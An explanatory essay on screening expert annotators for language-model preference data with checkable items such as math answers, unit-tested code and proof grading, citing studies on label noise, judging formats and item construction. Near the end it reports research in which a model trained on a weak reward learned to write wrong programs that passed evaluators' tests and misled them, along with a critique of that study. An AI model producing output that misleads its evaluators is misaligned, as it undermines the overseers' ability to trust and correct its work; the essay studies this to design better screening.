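# Screening expert annotators with math problems, unit-tested code and other checkable tasks

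## Why researchers screen experts with answers a machine can check

Companies that build language models pay people to compare the models' answers, then train the models on those judgments. In fields such as mathematics and programming, they hire experts because the researchers running the project often cannot tell which of two answers is better. These researchers must therefore judge the competence of applicants who may know the subject better than they do. They can do this by testing applicants on questions whose answers can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion, such as a calculation with a single numerical result or a program that has to pass a set of tests. Researchers can also mix unmarked questions of this kind into ordinary work to check whether the experts are still doing the job well.

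### How comparisons train a model

An annotator is a person paid to label or compare model answers. Much of the work is making preference comparisons, which means judging which of two answers to the same prompt is better. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how annotators did this for Meta. Each annotator wrote a prompt, read responses from two variants of the model, picked the better one and rated how much better it was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons this way.

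The developer uses the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for quality. If *a* is the score of the answer the annotator chose and *b* the score of the one the annotator rejected, training tries to make this quantity small for every comparison:

loss = −log σ(*a* − *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model for turning comparisons into scores, in which σ(*a* − *b*) is the probability that a person prefers the first answer. Developers then tune the language model towards answers with high scores. From then on, the reward model's scores replace the annotators' judgments and reflect their mistakes.

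Suppose the reward model already scores the better answer 2 points above the worse one. A correct label gives a loss of 0.13 and barely moves the scores. If the annotator picks the wrong answer, the loss is 2.13, and the label pushes the gap between the scores about seven times as strongly, in the wrong direction. Over many similar pairs, the model still learns to score the better answer higher if most labels are correct, but the gap shrinks as errors become more common. The best-fitting gap is about 2.2 points with one label in ten wrong, and about 0.85 with three in ten wrong.

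Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found much the same pattern in practice after swapping labels in a public dataset and training reward models on it. The average gap halved once about 16% of the labels were wrong for a small model, and about 33% for a larger one. But with 10% of the labels wrong, the share of pairs that the reward model ranked correctly fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who watched only that figure would hardly notice the errors. The effect also depended heavily on which labels were wrong. Swapping 30% of the labels left the signal largely intact when the swaps were confined to the clearest pairs, but nearly destroyed it when they were confined to the closest pairs.

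Experts probably see a disproportionate number of close pairs, because developers need them for comparisons such as two proofs that both read well, one of which has a gap in the middle. This is an inference, since Wu's data were general conversations, not specialist work. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) offers some support. It reports estimated noise in public preference datasets ranging from minor to nearly 50%, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts.

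Developers also can't count on annotators to catch their own mistakes. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 online participants chose between two answers and then justified their choice. On some trials, the page showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and their justifications for the swapped answers were as long as those for answers they had actually chosen. Specialists might do better than these crowd workers, who were reading unfamiliar text, but a written justification is still weak evidence that a label is sound.

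### Agreement with the researchers' own labels

The usual way to screen annotators is to see whether they agree with the people who are hiring them. Touvron and colleagues put candidates through four tests:

- A 50-minute test covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. Candidates needed 90% on its first part to go on to the rest.
- A 42-question test covered sensitive topics, the ranking of answers and two pieces of writing. Candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers and score 4 out of 5 on the writing.
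- A 31-question test had candidates grade answers and rank different answers to the same prompt. Meta's team members had answered the questions first, and a candidate passed by agreeing with the team on more than 26 of them.
- In a final writing test, candidates answered at least 6 of 18 prompts, and Meta's staff graded the responses by hand.

The 31-question test used the team's answers as gold labels, which are labels a project treats as correct and scores annotators against. The pass mark was 27 out of 31, or 87%.

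This design suits much of what Meta wanted. How a chatbot should handle a sensitive topic is a matter of company policy, so a candidate who departs from the policy is wrong by definition. The design works less well when a question has a true answer that the researcher may not know. Suppose the researcher's gold labels are right on 80% of a set of hard comparisons, an expert candidate is right on 95%, and their errors are independent. The two agree when both are right, which happens 76% of the time, and when both are wrong, which happens 1% of the time. The expert scores 77% and fails a test with an 80% pass mark. Even a candidate who never made a mistake would score only 80%, which is about 25 matches on a 31-question test and two short of Meta's mark, because getting full marks requires repeating all the researcher's errors.

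A researcher cannot tell from the score alone who was wrong when answers disagree. The researcher can review the disputed items and ask the candidate to explain, which sometimes settles the matter. But the researcher then has to judge an argument in the candidate's field, which was the original difficulty.

### Securing the labels by review

A project can also concentrate on checking the labels. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) at Salesforce needed mathematicians to grade every step of 200 solutions that three leading models had written to recent olympiad problems, most of which required proofs. The data company Turing supplied 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The researchers did not rely on the degrees alone. They first ran a pilot of several rounds, in which they annotated three solutions themselves, went over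 samples with the annotators and revised the instructions based on the annotators' comments. During the main work they spot-checked each batch, and Turing had every solution annotated once and then reviewed three times.

The pilot was needed partly to teach annotators the project's conventions. Under the project's rules, a step that builds on an earlier error is itself incorrect, even if its own logic is sound. If step 1 states that 1 + 1 = 3, and step 2 adds 5 to get 8, both steps are wrong. A mathematician who marked step 2 as correct would have broken this rule without making a mathematical error, and couldn't have known the rule from expertise alone.

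The work produced 1,860 labelled steps and took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution. That may be reasonable for a benchmark, which a developer builds once and uses many times, but it is a very slow way to produce training data. Comparing ten thousand pairs of such proofs would take some 50,000 hours. Pandit and colleagues could also give the annotators official solutions as references, because olympiads publish them, but a prompt that an annotator has just made up has no official solution. Review also shifts the hiring problem from annotators to reviewers, since somebody still has to decide whether the reviewers are competent.

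### Three kinds of checker

A checkable item is a test question for which a mechanical checker determines the correct response, regardless of what the researcher believes. Checkers come in three forms.

Answer matching is the simplest kind of automatic check. For example, a question might ask for the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 5, which is 1. Software compares the candidate's response with the stored answer, either as text or, if 1/2 and 0.5 should count as equal, with a program that handles algebra. The weakness of this method is that a correct final answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was correct. Pandit and colleagues point this out for language models, but it is also true of people. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method.

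For code, the checker is a test suite, a set of inputs with the outputs that a correct program must produce. If the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list, one test might pair the input 3, 1, 2 with the output 2. A program that takes the middle entry without sorting the list returns 1 and fails. Barber and Denain, who gathered input from 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, describe a version that developers use to train models. The model is given a real code repository, frozen at a point where some tests fail, and has to fix the bug so that they pass. A developer could give the same task to a job candidate.

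A proof checker, such as Lean, verifies proofs written in a formal language. For example, to show that the sum of two even numbers is even, a candidate writes the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n*, and their sum as 2(*m* + *n*). The program accepts the proof only if every step follows by the rules. It therefore tests the candidate's reasoning, which answer matching does not. However, the candidate must know the formal language, and many excellent mathematicians do not.

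A checkable item can still contain a mistake, because a person enters the stored answer, writes the tests or states the theorem. But a candidate can demonstrate the mistake to a researcher who knows less than they do, using a calculation or a failing program.

All three checkers support two kinds of question. On a solving item, the candidate produces the answer or program. On a judging item, the candidate evaluates existing answers that the checker has already marked right or wrong. For example, a developer could show two programs for computing a median, one of which doesn't sort the numbers first, and ask which is better. Such pairs can be easy to make. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training models from human feedback, Lambert notes that developers can build preference pairs in mathematics automatically by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one. He is discussing training data,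 but the same pairs would also work for testing people.

Checkable items can serve as an entry test, which a candidate must pass before getting paid work, or as hidden items, which the developer mixes unmarked into the ordinary work as an audit. The audit matters because a candidate who did well on the test may later tire, hurry or hand the work to a chatbot. Several of the people Barber and Denain spoke to regard maintaining quality after hiring as the harder part of the business. One founder said that managing experts and controlling quality is more difficult than finding them.

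### What a test score has to predict

Developers use these tests to predict how well someone will compare answers that no machine can check. The score measures a different ability, so the prediction depends on two inferences.

One inference is that a person who can solve a problem can also tell a good solution from a bad one when somebody else has written it. But a person could have either skill without the other. Lambert tells his students that judging is far easier than generating, and that people can say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. If so, a test made of solving items turns away people who would have judged well. Conversely, someone who solves a problem quickly by their own method may read a stranger's argument carelessly, particularly if it is fluent and reaches the right answer. Experiments would have to establish how often either happens.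 A developer who screens with judging items does not need this inference.

The other runs from checkable to open-ended answers, and no choice of test items avoids it. Open-ended comparisons are preference comparisons in which no mechanical check can show which answer is better, so they can't appear on the test. A researcher at a smaller AI lab told Barber and Denain that many programming solutions will pass the unit tests, but some make better design trade-offs. A programmer might spot every failing program and still choose poorly between two that pass. General ability and care presumably help with both tasks, so there is reason to expect some connection, but its strength has to be measured.

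The second inference matters a great deal because much of what developers now buy from experts has no mechanical check. According to 科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, a Chinese-language feature that draws on interviews with more than thirty workers, software is the exception because a model can test whether code runs, whereas no objective test settles whether a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy is good. Companies therefore pay professionals to write rubrics, which are detailed lists of what a good answer must contain, and ideal answers to go with them. Some experts explain their reasoning step by step for a model to learn from, and others write requests designed to make the current model fail. Developers also buy tasks with automatic graders, mostly at $200 to $2,000 each by Barber and Denain's account, but the grader may be a language model applying a rubric, in which case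 the quality of the task depends on the judgment of whoever wrote it.

Psychologists who study hiring define a test's predictive validity as the correlation between people's scores on it and the later quality of their work. They call the measure of that quality the criterion. For a typing test, an employer can easily get the criterion by counting words and errors. To measure predictive validity for open-ended comparisons, the developer first needs trustworthy judges, other than the annotators being evaluated, to decide which answers were better.

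## Asking candidates to solve problems or to judge solutions

Judging items seem the natural entry test for annotators, who mostly judge answers that other people wrote. Solving items, however, are harder to pass by luck and leave less room for argument about who was right. If good solvers were reliably good judges, a developer would lose very little by using solving items. Studies of mathematicians and programmers offer some evidence on whether they are, but most of these studies inferred solving ability from participants' jobs, degrees or years of experience rather than measuring it.

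### One programming problem in five formats

Suppose the problem is to write a function that takes a string of characters and returns the length of the longest run of one repeated character. For "aabbbc" the answer is 3, and for an empty string it is 0. Here is an attempt in Python:

```
 1  def longest_run(s):
 2      best, run, prev = 0, 0, None
 3      for c in s:
 4          if c == prev:
 5              run = run + 1
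 6          else:
 7              best = max(best, run)
 8              run = 1
 9              prev = c
10      return best
```

The program reads one character at a time and counts the length of the current run. Whenever the character changes, it compares the run that just ended with the longest so far. It correctly returns 3 for "aabbbc". But it never compares the last run in a string, because no change of character follows it, so for "abbb" it returns 1 instead of 3. Changing line 10 to `return max(best, run)` fixes the mistake.

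A solving item would give the candidate only the problem description. The checker would run the candidate's function on strings, including some that end in their longest run. To pass, the candidate would have to write working code and think of that case without a hint.

In the simplest judging item, candidates see the program above and decide whether it is correct. They can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Someone who wrongly believes that line 8 should restart the count at 0 will call the program faulty and get full credit. Results from language models suggest that the gap between recognising a faulty solution and finding its error can be wide. Pandit and colleagues used their graded olympiad solutions to test AI models as graders, and GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, marked 94% of the faulty solutions as faulty. When asked to name the first wrong step, it picked the right one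 in only 63% of them.

Asking for the first wrong step therefore tests more. The candidate reads a solution in numbered steps and gives the number of the first error, or answers that there is none. For the longest-run problem, the steps might be:

1. Keep a count of the current run and a record of the longest run so far.
2. If a character matches the one before it, add 1 to the count.
3. If it differs, compare the finished run with the record and restart the count at 1.
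4. Every run ends when the character changes, so by the end of the string the record covers every run.
5. Return the record.

Step 4 is false, because the last run ends with the string. This format is also close to some paid work, such as the labelling behind PRM800K, OpenAI's dataset of graded steps in mathematical solutions. But a test suite can show only that the finished program fails, not which step is wrong. The item's writer has to decide that, and should prefer steps that make a definitely false claim.

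With code, the developer can instead take a working program, plant a bug and ask which line contains it. Telling candidates that there is a bug makes the task easier than the job, where much of the difficulty may be in suspecting that one exists. Çalikli and Bacchelli, who ran an online code-review experiment with 150 participants, report that software developers often miss even common, easily detected security flaws, and that reviewers' attitudes and habits may be a significant cause. In a similar experiment with 146 participants, most of them software developers, prompting reviewers to look for a flaw helped, but many still missed it. The developer can avoid hinting that a program has a bug by including some programs without one.

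The developer also has to limit how many lines a candidate may name, because some of what looks like skill at finding bugs may be a willingness to flag more lines. When researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws, those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

Finally, the developer can show the faulty program beside a correct one and ask which is better. This has the same form as a preference comparison, and CodePrefBench, a benchmark of code comparisons, includes pairs of this kind. But if the two programs differ only in line 10, the candidate knows where to look. The fault is harder to locate if the programs take different approaches to the problem, and such pairs also look more like the work of two models.

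The table compares the formats. The times are rough estimates for an experienced programmer on this example.

| Format | Main skill | Chance that a blind guess succeeds | Time | Likeness to comparing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the function | Producing working code | Close to zero | 5–10 minutes | Low |
| Mark the program right or wrong | Noticing that something is wrong | 1 in 2 | 1–2 minutes | Fairly high |
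| Find the first wrong step | Following an argument and locating its error | 1 in 6 | 2–3 minutes | Fairly high |
| Find the planted bug | Tracing a failure to its source | 1 in 10 | 2–3 minutes | Medium |
| Choose between a right and a wrong program | Telling good work from bad | 1 in 2 | 2–3 minutes | High |

Differences in the chance of guessing an item correctly compound over a test. On ten items with two possible responses each, a candidate who guesses throughout has about a 5% chance of getting eight or more right. With six possible responses each, the chance is about 1 in 50,000. A candidate who knows a little will have a better chance, for example by ruling out some lines of code as the location of a bug.

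The time needed also rises steeply with difficulty. Annotators working for Pandit and colleagues took 90 minutes on average to grade one olympiad solution step by step, before any review, and up to four hours for the longest solutions, so an entry test has to use much shorter ones.

### Why scores differ between judging formats

A candidate will usually score higher on pairs than on single solutions, even if the pairs contain no clue. Signal detection theory, a standard model in the psychology of perception, explains why. Suppose reading a solution gives the candidate an impression of how sound it is. Correct solutions make a better impression on average, but the impression varies from one solution to the next. To mark a single solution, the candidate has to decide whether the impression is good enough, but with a pair they can pick the solution that made the better impression.

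If the average impressions of right and wrong solutions are *d* standard deviations apart, and half the solutions are right, the best achievable scores are:

single solutions: Φ(*d*/2)  pairs: Φ(*d*/√2)

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z*. For *d* = 2, the candidate would judge 84% of single solutions and 92% of pairs correctly, so the two formats need different pass marks.

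When candidates judge single solutions, their scores also depend on how readily they approve things. In the data of Pandit and colleagues, annotators had marked 58% of the steps correct, so a grader who approved every step would score 58%. Weak models came close to doing this. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, approved 98% of the correct steps but caught only 10% of the faulty ones, so it graded 61% of all steps correctly. Pandit and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on correct and on faulty steps. Llama scored 54% on this measure, barely better than the 50% that anyone gets by approving everything. A developer who asks candidates to mark single solutions should also use balanced accuracy. Pairs mostly avoid the problem, because candidates can't approve both answers.

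### How mathematicians and students judge proofs

Some experiments in mathematics education closely resemble judging items. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock asked 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students at Loughborough University to decide whether six short proofs were valid. Three contained clear mistakes. One of these was meant to show that if *n*² is divisible by 3, then so is *n*, but it began by writing *n* as 3*m*, which assumes the conclusion.

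All 12 mathematicians rejected all three faulty proofs, while the students accepted them in 28 of 54 judgments, about as often as if they had guessed. The students had met an entry requirement of two A grades and a B in their final school exams, and had completed two semesters of proof-based calculus and linear algebra. Their record suggests that they could solve many problems, but they were not competent judges of even short proofs.

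The study doesn't show how much solving ability helps people judge solutions. The mathematicians were presumably much better than the students at writing proofs, but Inglis and Alcock inferred this from the mathematicians' jobs and did not test it. Mathematicians have also spent years reading other people's work, so experience with either writing or reading proofs could explain why they did so well.

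Eye-tracking gave some indication of what the students were missing. Both groups averaged roughly two minutes per proof, with no significant difference between them, but the students spent 55% of that time looking at formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians also moved back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, apparently to work out why one followed from the other. Candidates who are only asked to solve problems don't have to check someone else's argument in this way.

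The other three proofs had no such clear errors, and the mathematicians split 7 to 5, 5 to 7 and 6 to 6 over whether they were valid. Some of those who rejected a proof said it was badly organised, and others said it relied on unstated assumptions. The exact splits mean little with only 12 people, but mathematicians also disagreed substantially in a larger study. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, showed one undergraduate calculus proof to 109 research mathematicians. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Most of those who accepted it stood by their verdict after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised, so they must have thought the problem didn't matter.

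Mathematicians' disagreements about what counts as a proof probably don't extend to proofs in general. If they did, they would be a serious objection to judging items. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians largely agreed about typical proofs that used standard methods, but disagreed about a visual argument and one that relied on a computer. Many of those who disagreed also knew that their colleagues might not share their view.

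A developer can avoid most of the trouble by choosing solutions with definite errors and telling candidates how strict to be. It also helps to tell them who wrote the solution. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians evaluated six arguments in interviews, and their evaluations of the same argument depended on whether the researchers attributed it to a mathematician or an undergraduate. If candidates aren't told who wrote a solution, one may assume it is a student's homework and forgive a gap that another, assuming it is from a journal article, would reject.

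Experts may agree more easily when they compare two proofs than when they judge whether one is valid. In *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) had 38 mathematicians compare how well different proofs explained the same proposition, and found extremely high agreement. This is encouraging for the pair format, since explanatory value seems harder to define than validity. But the question and the proofs both differed from those used to test agreement on validity, so the result doesn't show that comparing proofs produced the agreement.

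### Experience and code review

Evidence from programming also suggests that a candidate's background, even a long career in software, cannot replace a test. None of the 30 developers who reviewed the small web application found all seven flaws, and more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. Skilled programmers may still be better reviewers, since years of experience are only a rough guide to programming skill.

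More specific experience may matter more. In an analysis of 159,254 code reviews from the Chromium browser project, files were less likely to contain security flaws if their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews that fixed such flaws. This is only a correlation, and the way a project assigns reviewers may distort it. But it fits the idea that people learn to judge a particular kind of mistake by dealing with it, and a general programming test would not measure that experience.

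### How recent projects chose people to grade proofs

Since 2025, several research projects have hired mathematicians to grade proofs written by AI. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) came closest to selecting judges for their ability to solve problems. Its 13 judges had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of their country's selection for it. Together they graded 5,062 proofs as correct or incorrect.

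Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge is wrong with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*²

This gives an error rate of about 5% per judge. The true rate could be higher, because both judges can miss the same subtle error and agree on the wrong verdict. After the first few hundred proofs, judges also saw an AI-written summary of each proof's possible problems, which could have led both to notice the same faults and overlook others.

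Even so, this good result suggests that people with an excellent solving record can make good judges. It doesn't show how much of their accuracy came from their solving ability, because they also had clear instructions and, where available, official solutions, and there was no group of weaker solvers to compare them with. Most of their disagreements arose because someone had overlooked an error, and only a minority came from confusion about the rules. A solving test would do little to detect such oversights in people who can plainly follow the proof.

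Other projects relied on academic credentials or personal recommendations:

- *QEDBENCH* (2026) used 48 evaluators who had at least taken PhD-level courses in mathematics or theoretical computer science, and matched them to problems in the fields in which they published. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements.
- Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, needed people to grade 39 AI-written solutions to research problems. They asked the authors of the problems to suggest referees and recruited 30, three for each problem. Two or three referees graded each solution without knowing which system had produced it.
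- *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a calibration phase in which experts aligned their judgments and agreed on how to handle unusual cases. They then graded proofs out of 7 with a marking scheme for each problem.

These methods make sense for a small project, where the author of a research problem may personally know most of the people who could referee a solution. A company that needs hundreds of annotators cannot recruit them this way, and it can rarely afford to have two or three experts grade everything.

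The referees recruited by Abouzaid and colleagues also noticed that the AI systems tended to work through routine parts of a proof in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest steps, sometimes with only an appeal to standard arguments. A judge of such proofs has to notice what is missing. Someone who is very good at producing the missing argument can still fail to notice that it isn't there, particularly if they fill in the gap in their head as they read.

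### Solving and judging in language models

Researchers can measure solving and judging more easily in AI models than in people. Pandit and colleagues found that the models that were best at spotting errors were roughly the same ones that were best at solving hard math problems. They suggest that a grader may need a certain level of solving ability to grade well. If the same is true of people, a solving test could at least screen out candidates who could not follow the answers.

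They also compared how well three models solved problems with how well they graded their own solutions. On almost every problem, a model graded a larger share of the steps correctly than it had got right when solving. The researchers conclude that grading tends to be easier than solving, and Lambert tells his students the same.

This result is compatible with grading being much easier than solving, but a fairly poor grader could also produce it. A model that gets 60% of its steps right and then approves all of them has graded 60% correctly without any judgment. To beat its solving score, it only has to catch a few more errors than it raises false alarms. Models and people may also differ in how the two skills are related, so the findings are a reason to test the link in people but can't replace that test.

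### Letting candidates run code

In programming, the developer also has to decide whether candidates may run the code they are judging, because running it changes what the items measure. A candidate who can run the longest-run program doesn't have to trace it by eye, but still has to choose an input that exposes the fault. Anyone who tries only "aabbbc" will see the correct answer and approve a faulty program.

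Gong, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *CoSQA+*, studied a similar task: deciding whether a Python function does what a search engine query describes. One query was for code that checks whether a folder exists and creates it if not. A function that looked suitable created only the folders above the one requested, which became obvious when a test program ran it.

Three developers with three to five years of professional experience wrote and ran test programs for 1,000 pairs of searches and functions to establish the correct labels. They discussed disagreements and settled the labels by majority vote. Measured against these labels, people without test programs were right 89.1% of the time, compared with 93.9% for an AI agent that could write and run tests.

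The difference of 4.8 percentage points is between people without tests and an AI with them, so it does not show how much people gain from running code. The people who did use tests supplied the correct labels, so they had no accuracy score. The labels may also favour any method that uses tests, because many searches are ambiguous and writing a test means choosing one interpretation.

The study contains a fairer comparison, but it involves AI rather than people. DeepSeek-V3, the language model behind the agent, was right 88.3% of the time when it only read the code. A version of the agent that ran tests but could not repair them when they crashed scored 85.4%. Adding a component that fixed the crashes raised accuracy to 93.9%. Tests helped only once they worked reliably, and the same is probably true for candidates. Developers who let candidates run code should provide an environment with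 the necessary software already installed, or the screening will partly measure patience with installation errors.

Gong and colleagues found that people who used test programs agreed with each other more than those who did not, but took longer. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was 0.82 among the experts who used test programs and 0.60 among people who did not. Writing and running tests took 34 minutes per item, compared with 8 minutes for reading alone. In an hour, a candidate could judge seven functions by reading them, or fewer than two by writing full test programs. Trying a few inputs in a ready-made environment would take an amount of time between the two.

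Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *BigCodeArena* that people need to see code run to judge it reliably. They built a public website where users enter a request, try programs written by two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site collected more than 14,000 conversations in five months, some from 15 volunteer experts. Much of the work was visual, such as web pages and games. Two programs for a photo gallery can look equally reasonable as code, yet one may produce an attractive page and the other a poor one.

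The researchers kept 4,731 votes for their rankings, leaving out conversations in which nobody ran the code, so the rankings can't be used to tell how the same people would have voted from reading alone. The evidence on running code comes from AI judges, most of which agreed with the human votes more often when they received the results of running the programs. This is to be expected, because the voters had seen those results too, but it does show that a judge who sees only the code is missing information that affects people's preferences, at least for programs with something to look at.

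The simplest policy is to give candidates the same tools they will have on the job. If annotators will be able to run programs, a test without that option may turn away people who would have done the work well. If annotators will only see the text of an answer, candidates should not be able to run programs during the test.

### When to combine solving and judging

Giving candidates problems to solve is most useful when annotators will have to work out the answer themselves before they can judge a solution. This is often true in advanced mathematics, where a prompt may have no official solution and a wrong proof can be very persuasive. Problems to solve also suit jobs that include writing problems or model answers, because candidates then do some of the actual work during screening. Rejections are also easy to defend, since a candidate can do little to dispute a program that crashes or a numerical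 answer that is wrong.

For a job that only involves comparing answers, judging items should count for most of the score, because they test the relevant skill directly and a developer can fit more of them into the same time. The Loughborough students' results suggest that a test with only solving items could admit people who cannot reliably reject a bad argument.

A mixed test lasting an hour might include three solving items of ten minutes each and a dozen judging items of two or three minutes. The solving items would establish basic competence in the subject, and the developer could set a modest standard for them and select mainly on the judging items. The developer could also check how closely candidates' scores on the two parts are related. If almost everyone who does well on the judging items also passes the solving items, the developer can drop the solving items and save half an hour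 per candidate.

A single item can also test both skills. The developer can ask for a string on which the longest-run program fails, instead of asking whether the program is correct. The checker runs the faulty program and a correct one on the candidate's string and accepts the string if the results differ. A candidate who answers "abbb" has both judged the program and proved that it is faulty. Someone who has not understood the bug is less likely to find such a string, at least if they can't run the program.

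The same approach works for some mathematical errors. One of the faulty proofs that Inglis and Alcock used relies on the claim that any number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same. The number 9 disproves this, because its only prime factor is 3, and a computer can check that. But the method works only when the error is a false statement. The proof that began by assuming its own conclusion goes wrong at that first step, yet no number disproves the assumption, because every number whose square is divisible by 3 is a multiple of 3. For errors of that kind, the developer has to ask candidates where the argument goes wrong.

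## Building the items and checking the answer key

A judging item needs two answers to the same problem, one right and one wrong, with no other difference a candidate could exploit. Language models can produce the answers easily, and a checker can sort them into right and wrong. Most of the effort goes into removing clues to the right answer and finding the items the checker got wrong.

### Turning a problem into a pair

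The procedure is much the same for mathematics and code:

1. Choose a problem that has a checker, and have a model answer it many times.
2. Run the checker on every answer.
3. Discard the problem if almost all the answers are right or almost all are wrong.
4. Pair a right answer with a wrong one of similar length and style.
5. Delete comments that give the verdict away.
6. Put the two answers in random order.
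7. Try the item on a few people already known to be competent.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did much of this on a large scale in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on people's judgments.) Their method was designed to test reward models but would also produce items for people. Their dataset, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has 2,555 prompts from five public benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, science and short Python programs. Each prompt comes with 32 answers from one of four models, making 81,760 answers in all. The researchers generally dropped prompts that a model answered correctly less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. They set the lower limit because a model can guess the right option on a multiple-choice question even when its reasoning is nonsensical. They then drew five right–wrong pairs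 for each remaining prompt and randomised the order.

Sampling many answers makes it easier to find a right and a wrong answer of similar length. If 8 of the 32 answers are right, the developer can choose from 8 × 24 = 192 pairs. Frick and colleagues did not match lengths. They scored a rule that always prefers the longer answer, and on the programming pairs it was right only 31% of the time. A candidate who always chose the shorter program would therefore have scored about 69%, and only one of the 15 reward models and AI judges in the comparison did better. On the other four benchmarks the rule scored between 48% and 52%, so length was almost no help. Developers can check their own items by scoring a few rules like "pick the longer answer" or "pick the one with more comments". Each should be right about half the time.

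Style can also give the answer away. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, removed comments, balanced the order and left out ties when they built the 660 correctness pairs in CodePrefBench. But the right program in each pair was a reference solution written by a person, and the wrong one came from a language model, so a candidate who can recognise machine-written code could do well without finding any bugs. Taking both answers from the same model, as Frick and colleagues did, avoids this.

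A comment stating that a program fails on empty input gives away the answer and has to be removed. But some other comments may be worth keeping, because models also write reassuring comments above faulty code, and annotators will have to find the faults despite them in their paid work. When Liu and colleagues restored the comments, two AI judges they had trained without them became about 4 and 6 percentage points less accurate at picking the correct program. If the paid work will include comments, a test without any is probably easier than the job.

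### Why wrong answers should come from the current model

Planting an error in a correct answer is quicker than waiting for a model to make one, but Frick and colleagues argue that planted errors bias how mistakes look and where they occur. Item writers tend to flip a sign or delete a line. A model that has already learned to avoid such slips makes other mistakes, and annotators will have to catch those.

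How hard they are to catch can vary greatly between models. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a programming model by rewarding it whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem. They chose this reward to imitate human evaluators, who in a pilot had written only two or three simple tests per program. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after training, with ten minutes for each program and the option to run their own tests.

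Training hardly changed how often the model's programs were correct, but the students accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs it wrote after training, compared with 29.6% of those it wrote before. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness does not explain the increase. Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test a student tried, while some from the trained model passed every test the student tried. The trained model's code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more convoluted logic.

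Later work casts doubt on how far ordinary training has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that it cut short about a third of the programming problems before the model saw them. It also capped the length of the model's programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. In a companion experiment on reading comprehension, the model usually saw too little of a story to answer questions about it. When they supplied whole stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the model gaining reward while getting worse at the task. They did not rerun the programming experiment or the human evaluations.

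The critique matters less for someone designing a test. The students were much worse at rejecting the later programs, whatever made those programs deceptive, even though the two models were about equally good at the task. A developer who had screened those students on the first model's mistakes would have overestimated how well they could judge the second's. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports a similar problem with prose. Its evaluators tended to fill in the gaps in fluent, well-structured answers, and their scores stayed mostly positive even when the content was contradictory or out of date.

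A developer should therefore replace the wrong answers whenever the model annotators are judging changes substantially. Better models also make fewer mistakes on a given problem, so over time the developer will need harder problems to get wrong answers.

### When a right number follows from wrong reasoning

Answer matching can label a bad solution as the "right" one in a pair. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, taken from a model's work on a school-level problem. Sam wants to sell 120 crates of bread in a week. He sells 20 over the weekend, 15 on Tuesday, 12 on Wednesday and 18 on Thursday, and is closed on the other two days. By how many crates does he miss his target?

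Sam sold 65 crates, so he missed his target of 120 by 55. The model incorrectly added up his sales as 55 and subtracted that from 120 to get a shortfall of 65. It then used 65 as the number of crates sold and subtracted it from 120 again. The two mistakes cancel out, so the model's final answer of 55 is correct.

Suppose a developer pairs this solution with one that adds the sales correctly but then calculates 120 − 65 as 45. The first solution is thoroughly confused, while the second makes one arithmetic error, so a careful candidate could reasonably prefer the second and still be wrong according to the answer key.

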